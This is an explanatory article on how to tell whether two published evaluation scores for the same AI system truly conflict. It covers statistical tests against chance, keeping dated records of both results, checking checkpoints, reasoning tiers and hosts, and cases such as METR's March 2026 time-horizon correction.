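# Resolving conflicting evaluation results for the same AI system

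## What evaluation results measure and when two of them conflict

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a set of tasks, scores its output and publishes the result, most often as a success rate. Developers test their own systems before release. Government institutes and independent research organisations test many of the same systems, and regulators, buyers and researchers use the published figures to judge how capable or dangerous a system is. Competent evaluators quite often publish different figures for a system they all call by the same name. A mistake by one of them is only one of several possible explanations, and readers cannot tell which is right from the headline figures alone.

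In a hypothetical case, evaluator A reports that a model succeeds at 78% of tasks, and evaluator B reports 61% for the same model. Each used 500 tasks and recorded one pass or fail per task, so A counted 390 passes and B counted 305. A buyer who wants a success rate of at least 70% would accept the model based on A's figure and reject it based on B's.

### The parts of a result

A *model* is a trained network such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview or OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers save a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) many times. Each saved version is a *checkpoint*, and one model name can cover several checkpoints.

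Evaluations always test a model as part of a larger system. This *system under test* is everything that produced the outputs: the model version, the settings a company serves it with, its safeguards and its tools. A chatbot with web search and the same chatbot without it are different systems under test, even though they use the same model.

The *harness* is the software that feeds tasks to the model, manages its memory and tools, and collects its outputs. For a programming task, a harness might open a copy of a software project, pass the model's commands to a terminal and save the final code. Many people call this software a scaffold. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs and grades a whole evaluation, and "agent harness" or "scaffold" for the software that lets a model act as an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting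 Right* (2026) says the field's vocabulary has grown faster than any shared understanding of it. "The harness" may therefore refer to different software in different reports.

*Elicitation* is how an evaluator brings out a system's ability, through the choice of prompts, tools, memory, reasoning effort, number of attempts and budget. An evaluator who allows five attempts at each problem and counts any success will usually record a higher rate than one who allows a single attempt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the ten-government International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes elicitation as an experimental process in which evaluators adjust settings step by step and document each change. The *protocol* is the full written procedure, from access and elicitation to scoring and analysis.

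Every test set represents a larger range of tasks, called the *task population*. GPQA Diamond, a popular benchmark, has 198 multiple-choice science questions, but people use it mainly to learn how well a system answers hard science questions in general.

These choices determine the *estimand*, the exact quantity that a result estimates. Even "78% on coding" is too vague to specify one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much detail a full statement needs in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In AISI's test setup, with 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. Dropping or changing any of these conditions changes the quantity that the number refers to.

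Even one success rate on one benchmark can be an estimate of two different quantities. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all similar questions. The best estimate of both may be 78%, but the error bars are wider for generalized accuracy because they include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. NIST found pairs of models whose benchmark accuracy may differ significantly while their generalized accuracy does not.

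The *standard error* measures that uncertainty as the typical distance between the result and the true value if the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times with fresh tasks from the same population. Evaluator A's 78% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so a true rate of 76% or 80% would not be surprising, but 70% would be very surprising.

### Chance, different questions, and real disagreement

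Some gaps between published results are due to chance, and the limited size of the test is enough to explain them. One evaluator may have drawn slightly easier tasks, or the model may have happened to answer well, and the gap would shrink or change sign if the tests were repeated. Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, and *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

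Other gaps arise because the evaluators asked different questions. If A allowed 100 million tokens per task and B allowed 2.5 million, they measured what the model can do with different token budgets. Both results can be right, and more data won't make them agree. AISI caps its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and says that the cap understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks.

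Two results are hardest to reconcile when they are reported as estimates of the same quantity but differ by more than chance can explain. At least one of them is then not what its report describes. The harness may have a bug, the scoring rule may reject correct answers, or the developer may have replaced the checkpoint without changing its name. Finding a condition that neither report recorded can also resolve the conflict, by showing that the evaluators were unknowingly measuring different things.

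The headline figures for A and B aren't enough to settle any of this, but a calculation from the published counts alone can rule out chance as the explanation.

### Testing whether a gap exceeds chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the formulas for evaluations of language models. He wrote mainly for people who compare two models, but the arithmetic is the same when two evaluators test one model. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error is

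SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

which gives 1.9 points for A (78% of 500) and 2.2 points for B (61% of 500). When the two sets of tasks are separate, the standard error of the gap combines the two:

SE of the gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

For A and B, the standard error of the gap is about 2.9 points. Dividing the 17-point gap by 2.9 gives a z-score of about 5.9. By convention, a z-score above 1.96 counts as significant, because luck would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time if the two true rates were equal. At 5.9, the probability is about three in a billion. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap is about 11 to 23 points.

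That calculation assumed that A and B used separate tasks. If they used the same 500, we can make a *paired comparison*, which looks at the difference task by task. Tasks that both evaluators scored as passes, or both as fails, contribute nothing to the gap. Suppose A recorded a pass and B a fail on 102 tasks, and B recorded a pass and A a fail on 17. The gap is still 85 tasks, or 17 points, but its standard error falls to about 2.0 points and z rises to 8.3. The standard error is smaller because neither evaluator could have drawn an easier set of tasks than the other by chance.

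Pairing requires task-level results, which evaluators often don't publish, but a reader without them can still make a fair guess at the paired standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is close to the standard error of one model's score alone. For A and B, that would be about 2 points, as in the invented counts above.

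Wang splits the total noise into *data noise*, which comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and *prediction noise*, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Running the model several times on each task and averaging the results reduces only prediction noise. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third is data noise, which only more questions can reduce.

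Pairing and averaging together can greatly reduce the score difference needed for significance. In Wang's example, a model solves about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. In an unpaired comparison with one run per model, its score must differ from another model's by 11 points to be significant. Pairing alone or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

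An evaluator who runs a system five times on the same tasks and reports the spread of the five averages has measured only prediction noise, not the data noise that comes from the choice of tasks. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning either model gives the same score, so the spread is zero and the gap looks reliable. But on a fresh set of 100 questions, a score would typically move by about 5, so a lead of 2 is too small to show which model is better. Evaluators can leave out data noise when estimating NIST's benchmark accuracy, but they have to include it when estimating generalized accuracy.

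Standard errors can also be too small, which is the main concern when two results are claimed to conflict. The basic formula treats every task as independent, but many test sets contain groups of related tasks, such as ten questions about one passage or one question translated into ten languages. A model that misreads the passage may miss all ten questions, so together they can provide little more information than one. Miller recommends the *clustered* standard error, which accounts for the correlation between tasks in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the basic one. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics questions in several languages, it was 1.88 times the basic one.

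Applied to the running example, those ratios change the picture a good deal.

| Assumption about the tasks of A and B | Standard error of the 17-point gap | z |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets, all tasks independent | 2.9 points | 5.9 |
| Same 500 tasks, paired comparison | 2.0 points | 8.3 |
| Separate sets, tasks related as strongly as in MGSM | 5.4 points | 3.2 |
| Separate sets, tasks related as strongly as in DROP | 8.7 points | 1.9 |

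In the bottom row, a gap of 17 points on 500 tasks each just fails the usual significance test. So z = 5.9 rules out luck only if the tasks are close to independent, which an analyst has to check by looking at the task list. Underestimated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Even at 60%, the z for A and B would be about 2.4, still past the threshold but by much less. The rest of the example assumes that the 500 tasks in each set are independent.

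### Two real gaps that chance could explain

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks independently of the developers, compared how people administer GPQA Diamond. The questions and answers are fixed, so little can vary except the prompt and the sampling settings, but popular software libraries differ on both. One prompts the model to think step by step and sets the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) to 0. Another uses a temperature of 0.5 and a prompt that requests a final line in a set format. The script that OpenAI published with gpt-oss uses a temperature of 1.0 and a much simpler prompt. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with various prompts and temperatures, and got average scores from 74% to 80%.

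The six-point gap does not show that the prompts affected the scores. Epoch AI judged the differences not statistically significant, given only 198 questions, and the formulas above support that judgment. For single passes through separate sets of 198 questions, the standard error of the gap would be 4.2 points and z about 1.4. Because the questions were the same each time, a paired comparison is appropriate, and by Wang's rule of thumb it would reduce the standard error to about 3 points and raise z to about 2, which is borderline. But 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest of several scores, and comparing only the extremes will produce a gap this large by chance more than 5% of the time. The best and most direct evidence is that Epoch AI's repeated runs of the same implementation varied over a similar range. Two evaluators who reported 74% and 80% for gpt-oss on this benchmark would therefore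 have no conflict to resolve.

Very small samples need different methods. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint with the same model name, which finished in 6 of 10 runs.

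The success rate doubled from 30% to 60%, but the difference is not statistically significant by *Fisher's exact test*, which suits counts this small. It gives the probability that a random split of the twenty runs into two groups of ten would divide the nine successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6, which is about 37% (p ≈ 0.37). Against 3 successes in 10, the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 in 10 to bring p below 0.05, since 8 in 10 gives 0.07. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of a significant result.

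The usual formula for the standard error is unreliable at this scale. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true rates and checked how often each kind of error bar contained the true rate. The usual bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, 95% bars contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The problem is clearest when a system fails all ten of its runs, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the system can never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones instead. The Wilson interval for no successes in ten runs is 0 to 28%. For the earlier Mythos checkpoint it is 11% to 60%, and for the newer one 31% to 83%, so the two intervals overlap from 31% to 60%.

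AISI says that the newer Mythos checkpoint delivered stronger cyber results, and it is probably right, because evidence beyond the counts of 3 and 6 from "The Last Ones" supports the claim. The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", AISI's other simulated network, in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had finished it before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which combines scores from several cyber benchmarks, likewise distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one of April. The two counts from "The Last Ones" alone would not be enough to tell whether the newer checkpoint was better or just lucky. Ties call for the same caution. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, which is very weak evidence that it equals the earlier Mythos checkpoint.

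### Why a non-significant gap does not prove agreement

Epoch AI used GPQA Diamond to test the common suspicion that developers overstate their own models' scores. It took one model from each of eight developers, compared the developer's reported score with the score Epoch AI measured, and divided each gap by the gap's standard error. (Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed.) The largest gaps were 2.8 points for Llama 4 Maverick, where the reported score was higher than Epoch AI's, and 2.7 points for Mistral Large, where it was lower. For GPT-5, the reported score was 85.7% and Epoch AI's was 84.5%. All eight p-values were between 0.32 and 0.95, far from statistical significance, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

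Epoch AI's results are good evidence against large inflation of developers' scores but poor evidence about small inflation. Its standard errors ran from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer's score had to differ from Epoch AI's by roughly 4 to 6 points before the test would flag it. For Llama 4 Maverick, the gap was 2.8 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is compatible with the developer's figure being 8 points too high, nearly 3 points too low, or exactly right.

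A second reason to think the test was lenient is that developer and evaluator used the same 198 questions, so the luck of which questions got into the benchmark affected both scores alike and should cancel out in the comparison. With so few questions, that luck probably accounts for much of the standard error of 2 to 3 points. With task-level results from both sides, a paired comparison would have had smaller error bars and might have revealed differences that this one missed. Epoch AI acknowledges other limits: it compared one model per developer, used a single benchmark, and assumed that its own scores had no systematic bias.

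Showing that two results agree requires an *equivalence test*. Before looking at the data, the analyst sets the largest gap that would not matter, say 3 points, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −3 and +3. None of the eight comparisons would pass at 3 points. Grok 4 comes closest, with a gap of 0.5 and a standard error of 2.0, but the 90% interval used in such a test runs from −2.8 to +3.8.

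An evaluator can also calculate in advance how small a gap a comparison could detect. By Miller's formula, under plausible assumptions about the noise, 198 questions with one answer each give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, the detectable gap falls to 7.5 points. Detecting a 3-point gap takes nearly a thousand questions, even if averaging has removed all the prediction noise. A and B, with 500 independent tasks each and no pairing, could expect to detect a gap of about 8 points. If they had reported 78% and 75%, the gap would have been too small to show whether they agreed.

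### The order of the checks

The gap between A and B is real if their tasks are independent, so something other than luck produced it. Finding out what is a matter of going through the possible causes, and the sensible order goes by cost:

1. Test the gap against chance, with the published counts and whatever the task list shows about related tasks.
2. Compare the two records, meaning each result together with its protocol, system identity, task list, uncertainty and, where possible, raw outputs. Check whether the evaluators tested the same system, elicited its ability in the same way, scored the outputs by the same rule and drew on the same tasks.
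3. Only then run the system again, in a *bridge study* that links the two evaluations by running shared systems or tasks under both sets of conditions.

The chance test takes a few minutes. Comparing records requires reading them and perhaps spending an afternoon rescoring the outputs, if the evaluators saved them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and environment interactions. It also tells them to record the model version, the provider that served it, the exact code version and all the settings, because the logs may be impossible to interpret later without these details.

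New runs can cost far more than comparing existing records. At up to 100 million tokens a run, AISI's ten attempts at "The Last Ones" could use a billion tokens. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one would take 40 runs of each of the two checkpoints, which could use eight billion. Starting new runs before reading the records is also likely to waste money, because A and B may differ in a dozen conditions, from the company that hosts the model to the design of the harness, and nobody knows which to vary until someone has compared the records. If the records show that A allowed five attempts per task and B allowed one, the first step is to count A's first attempts separately, which may require no new runs.

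## Keeping both results on record

Anyone comparing two results needs both as the evaluators first published them. Before anyone tries to explain a gap, someone should save a dated copy of each result with its protocol and outputs. Later findings should go in a separate note instead of being edited into the copy.

### Why freezing comes first

Published scores can change within hours. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% by 5.20pm, and later 4.2% again. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how Fortune's Emily Forlini found five altered metrics by comparing archived snapshots of the post. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The score for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which tests whether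 a model can write working software exploits, changed from 5.5% to 11.5%.

Observers disagree about what happened. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the checkpoint, harness and grading are still changing. The snapshots can't settle this because they preserve the scores but mostly not the conditions that produced them. One condition is known for Sol's 11.5%, which came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not offer commercially. Chen suggests requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

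Overwriting would do the same damage for evaluators A and B. Suppose B reads A's report, reruns the model with a larger budget and a new prompt, and replaces its own earlier score of 61% with 72%. The gap to A's 78% is now much smaller, but nobody can find out whether the budget or the prompt narrowed it, because the outputs behind the 61% are gone.

Picking a winner early also biases the search for errors. Most large evaluations contain some faults. If the buyer decides that A is probably right, engineers will search B's logs, fix a bug that marked some passes as failures, and take the smaller gap as confirmation. A may have an equally large bug that marked failures as passes, but nobody has looked for it. Applying every check to both records avoids this bias. An analyst who rereads 50 of B's failures for correct answers that were rejected should also reread 50 of B's passes for wrong answers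 that were accepted, and then do the same for A. The Next Web notes that some of OpenAI's edits helped Anthropic's models but that most favored OpenAI's. One-sided checking could produce that pattern without any intent to mislead.

### What a usable record contains

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common file format for evaluation results and a public database that held more than 200,000 of them by May 2026. The table lists what a record needs to settle a conflict, which later check depends on each item, and how far the format covers it.

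| Contents of the record | Check that needs it | Coverage in Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, its relation to the developer, dates | Weighing and reporting the results | Source required, date of the run optional |
| Model version, provider or serving software, safeguards, tools | Did both test the same system? | Model identifier required, provider optional, no separate field for safeguards |
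| Harness and its version, prompts, reasoning effort, attempts, budget | Did both elicit its ability in the same way? | Harness required, most settings optional |
| Scoring rule, and the grader's instructions if a model did the grading | Did both score by the same rule? | Metric required, grader optional |
| Task list, with a hash of each task | Did both use the same tasks? | Dataset required, hashes optional |
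| Number of tasks and runs, standard error | Testing against chance, and any averaging | Optional |
| Raw outputs for every task | Rescoring and paired comparison | Optional companion file |
| Status and history of changes | All of them | Proposed, not yet used in a dispute |

A *hash* is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. Hashes are useful even when the tasks already have numbers. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, a popular harness, on three models and compared the results task by task with HELM's official ones. One benchmark asks whether two product listings describe the same product. The official and new runs each had 1,000 examples with identical numbering, but none of the examples were the same. An update to a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, so the same random seed picked different pairs of products. Matching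 by number would have compared answers to different questions, but comparing hashes revealed the mismatch.

Raw outputs explained another mismatch. On a reasoning benchmark, HELM's official record gave Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, a score of zero, while the new run gave it a low score above zero. The official answers were empty because each one began with a line break, which the harness treated as the signal to stop, so it trimmed away all the text the model had generated. The two runs had apparently reached the model through different serving software. Batzner and colleagues could see the empty answers in their own format, but they needed HELM's original logs and source code to find the cause. An evaluator should therefore keep the harness's logs as well as a summary of them.

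Few published results include this much detail. In the Every Eval Ever database, the company that served the model is missing or unknown for 98% of results. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because 71% of the runs came from one source, the research-paper site alphaXiv. Even when each of the 31 source formats counts equally, only 27% of results include the serving company and 23% the temperature. The database's own format allows incomplete records and marks the gaps. This is better than filling in a likely default, because a later analyst would mistake a guessed temperature for a reported one.

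### What other reporting schemes cover

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for the reports that developers publish about testing new models for chemical and biological risks. A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for each it does not. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025 to look for changes that would most help readers understand the results. STREAM grades each report separately, so its grades can show that a developer has explained its own result well, but not how that result compares with a rival's.

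NIST has drafted broader, voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March 2026 and described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. Researchers at Princeton University responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with findings on the reliability of AI agents, which they considered directly relevant to the draft.

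NAAIMES, the international network that tells evaluators to keep full logs, excludes the interpretation of results from its guidance, so an evaluator who follows it will have good material for resolving a conflict but no procedure for doing so. The guidance also excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, and it refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents for the additional problems of testing agents, such as harness design.

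### Four statuses, and how to choose between them

Every Eval Ever has rules for results that disagree. Other researchers reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the difference came from the harness. Under the format's rules, both are valid records, each with its harness named. The maintainers do not decide which of two methodologically valid runs is correct. Once they accept a record, nobody can edit it, because later analyses may depend on it. If someone finds a mistake, the maintainers add a new record and link it to the original.

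Their proposal uses the same label, "superseded", for corrected mistakes and for other replacements. Four statuses make the difference clearer:

- *Stands*: nobody has shown that the result contains an error.
- *Corrected*: the evaluator found an error and published a new figure. The old record stays, with the cause and a link to the new one.
- *Withdrawn*: the evaluator no longer vouches for the result and has no replacement, perhaps because the source data were faulty.
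- *Superseded*: a better measurement has replaced a result that contained no known error.

A dispute alone doesn't change a record's status. Batzner and colleagues imagine developers who contest a leaderboard score because the leaderboard ran an outdated version of the harness. The score is still what that version produced, so the record stands. The maintainers flag it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new record from the current version.

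A result is an error only if the evaluator did not produce it the way its own protocol specifies. If B's protocol specifies five attempts per task but its software allowed only one, B's 61% needs correcting. If B deliberately chose one attempt and A thinks five would have been fairer, B's result is a credible rival to A's and stands.

### METR's correction of March 2026

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI agents, publishes *time horizons*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR has the model attempt about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results:

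P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software was supposed to find the h and β that best fit the data. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it also subtracted a penalty that grew with β², a technique called *regularisation*, and the penalty made every curve too shallow. Because strong models succeed at most of the tasks, their curves cross 50% near the long end of the test set, where there is little data. A shallower curve crosses later, so the penalty made the strongest models look better than they were.

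METR fixed the mistake on 3 March 2026, which lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reported METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours. The corrected estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% lower. The fix generally raised the 80% time horizons, because the penalty had lowered them.

Checking whether the two estimates differed by more than chance would have missed this error. The original 95% interval ran from 6 to nearly 98 hours, and Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR employee, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the later figure of about 12. Each estimate lies well inside the other's interval. But those intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about which tasks are in the test set, and the fix changed only the curve fitting,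 so the choice of tasks can't explain the difference of two and a half hours.

METR handled most of this well. It published the cause, the formula and a chart of every model's time horizon before and after the fix, and it listed the correction among its published work in its *Progress Report* (2026). The page most people consult, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is weaker. Its update log for 3 March has one line about a corrected regularisation mistake and omits the old values and the size of the change. A reader who finds 14.5 hours in a February article and 12 hours on METR's page could easily take them for two conflicting evaluations. A fuller entry would prevent that: "Claude Opus 4.6, 50% time horizon: about 14.5 hours, corrected on 3 March to 11 hours 59 minutes; the curve fit included an unintended penalty."

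The same page also shows METR's original series, Time Horizon 1.0, beside the current version that superseded it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the test set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and how the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The older estimates were less precise, but METR replaced them because it had a better test set, not because it had found a mistake in them.

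METR's post on the correction also reports two credible results for the same model. If METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That 40% drop is more than twice the size of the correction, but the higher figure is not an error. METR calls using only private tasks a reasonable choice, and attributes the drop mostly to a handful of public tasks on which the model did very well, apparently legitimately. Both figures can therefore stay on record, each with its task list.

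### A layout that keeps the results apart

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST, has a practical way to present differing results. Each chapter of its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) opens with a table that has separate rows for CAISI's overall assessment, CAISI's results and the results reported by Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer.

In the developer's row of the chapter on overall capabilities, CAISI quotes Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 is the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, with ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the same row, CAISI agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but adds that it was significantly weaker than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software benchmark. CAISI doesn't merge these into one verdict, so readers can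 see the claim, the objection and the evidence for the objection. In the chapters on cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards, CAISI notes in the developer's row that Z.ai reported no results, so that readers don't mistake the lack of results for agreement.

CAISI also adds notes to individual scores. One says that CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, harness and token budget. Another marks a DeepSeek V4 Pro score as an estimate from a subset of the tasks. An appendix describes how CAISI served the models and which safeguards were active.

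The layout has two weaknesses. First, the developer's row contains a general claim but no scores, so a reader can't test whether chance could explain the disagreement. CAISI says it reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test, but does not print Z.ai's figures beside its own. Second, CAISI writes both the overall assessment and the comment, although it is one of the two parties. For A and B, a fairer version would have a row for each evaluator with its score, standard error and main conditions, and each evaluator's comment on the other's result.

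### What happens when the labels are lost

On launch day, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, published both GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% score with its standard harness and the model's 99.9% score with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the standard harness. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage did so without mentioning the harness. When both models use the standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92. That is still very large, but 37 points of the reported lead came from switching harnesses.

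Both of Astra's scores were accurate, and ARC Prize had labelled them correctly. The error arose when journalists copied the numbers without the labels. This partly supports the objection that if two results are kept on record, everyone will quote the one they like. A developer will advertise 78% and a critic will cite 61%, while a single agreed figure would leave less room to choose.

Deleting a result does not remove it from circulation. If B took its 61% off its website, the number would survive in articles and screenshots, without the protocol that explains it. When only one figure is on record, readers also cannot tell that someone chose it over another. The Next Web could work out what was wrong with its own comparison because ARC Prize had published both scores with the harness for each. If ARC Prize had published only the 99.9%, the misleading comparison would have been much harder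 to detect.

Labels do need to be harder to lose, which is mostly a matter of presentation. ARC Prize now plans to publish the results from both harnesses side by side, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains how the harnesses differ. Evaluators can also include the main condition in the score's name. If A allowed five attempts, for example, its result would be called "78% with five attempts". Anyone who quotes one of two conflicting results should mention the other in the same sentence, and anyone who ranks models should use scores obtained under the same conditions. Some people will ignore these rules, but if both results are on record, anyone can show which one was left out.

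## Checking that both evaluators tested the same system

When two results differ by more than chance can explain, the first thing to check is whether both evaluators tested the same system. A shared model name is weak evidence that they did, because the checkpoint, the reasoning level, the company serving the model and the safeguards can all differ.

| Check | How a mismatch shows in the logs | What settles it |
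|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and date | Model identifiers without a date, or runs on either side of an update | The dated identifier in the responses; for downloaded weights, a hash of the files; failing both, the developer's confirmation |
| Reasoning tier | Very different token counts on the same task | The setting in the request, read together with the token counts |
| Numerical precision of the weights | Usually no visible sign | The host's specification, or the evaluator's own server configuration |
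| Host | Errors, timeouts or empty answers in one record only | The same tasks on the developer's own service |
| API (the interface that carries requests to the model) | Requests in different formats, or settings that had no effect | Raw requests and responses, and the developer's list of supported features |
| Context and output limits | Answers that stop mid-sentence, often at the same length | The limit in the request, the recorded reason for stopping and the longest answer the host returned |
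| Safeguards | Refusals, runs that end early, or answers from a second model | The access agreement, or the developer's confirmation |
| Tools | Tool calls in one record only | The list and definitions of tools in the request |

### Checkpoints and reasoning tiers

A model's short name is often not enough to identify the version tested. Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 under the old name, and AISI's two results for Mythos Preview also came from different checkpoints. Many developers put a date in the full identifier, as in "grok-4-0709", so an evaluator who logs it has most of the information needed to confirm the version. Outsiders can't inspect the weights behind an API, so when the identifier has no date, they depend on the developer to say which version it was serving during the evaluation.

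Confirming that both evaluators tested the same checkpoint rules out only one explanation for conflicting scores. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI believes the evaluation settings caused the gap, but it could not say which ones because people who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

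The reasoning tier is the level of effort a user selects, commonly low, medium or high. Changing it can affect a score as much as switching to a new model. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 41% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium, while the smaller o4-mini scored 21% at low effort and roughly twice that at medium.

A model may not receive the reasoning setting that an evaluator requested. When Epoch AI sent requests for gpt-oss to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, the setting did not get through correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who requested high effort and logged only the request would have recorded "high" without knowing about the error. Token counts are better evidence of the setting the model used, since a model at high effort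 normally writes far more before it answers.

### What Epoch AI found when it changed only the host

Any company with enough hardware can serve an *open-weight* model, one whose weights the developer has published for download. Epoch AI tested how much the choice of company matters. It ran gpt-oss 120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, kept everything else constant and averaged four runs for each combination. (Eight to 32 runs are usual, but Epoch AI chose four to save money.)

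Every model's score differed between hosts, by amounts that varied by model. Hosts were noticeably worse at serving the new GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI calls the host the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models, although in the same article it ranks the harness first on an agent benchmark. Small gaps between hosts are weak evidence of a real difference, however. If question difficulty is spread as in Miller's example, the gap between two four-run averages on the same 198 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to 4 points.

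The larger gaps had ordinary causes. Several hosts rejected requests for GLM-4.6 because too many arrived at once. Others returned empty or cut-off answers well before the output limit. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras enforced lower output limits than they advertised, and cut answers short even when the request set a higher limit. gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA Diamond properly, so Epoch AI dropped the hosts that could not provide that many. A few requests ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of tokens.

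Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed. Under that rule, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly would score 72% on a host where one request in ten fails even after the retries. The comparison therefore measures both answer quality and host reliability. That suits a study of hosts but would be misleading in a study of models. For its published scores, Epoch AI normally reruns failed requests until none remain.

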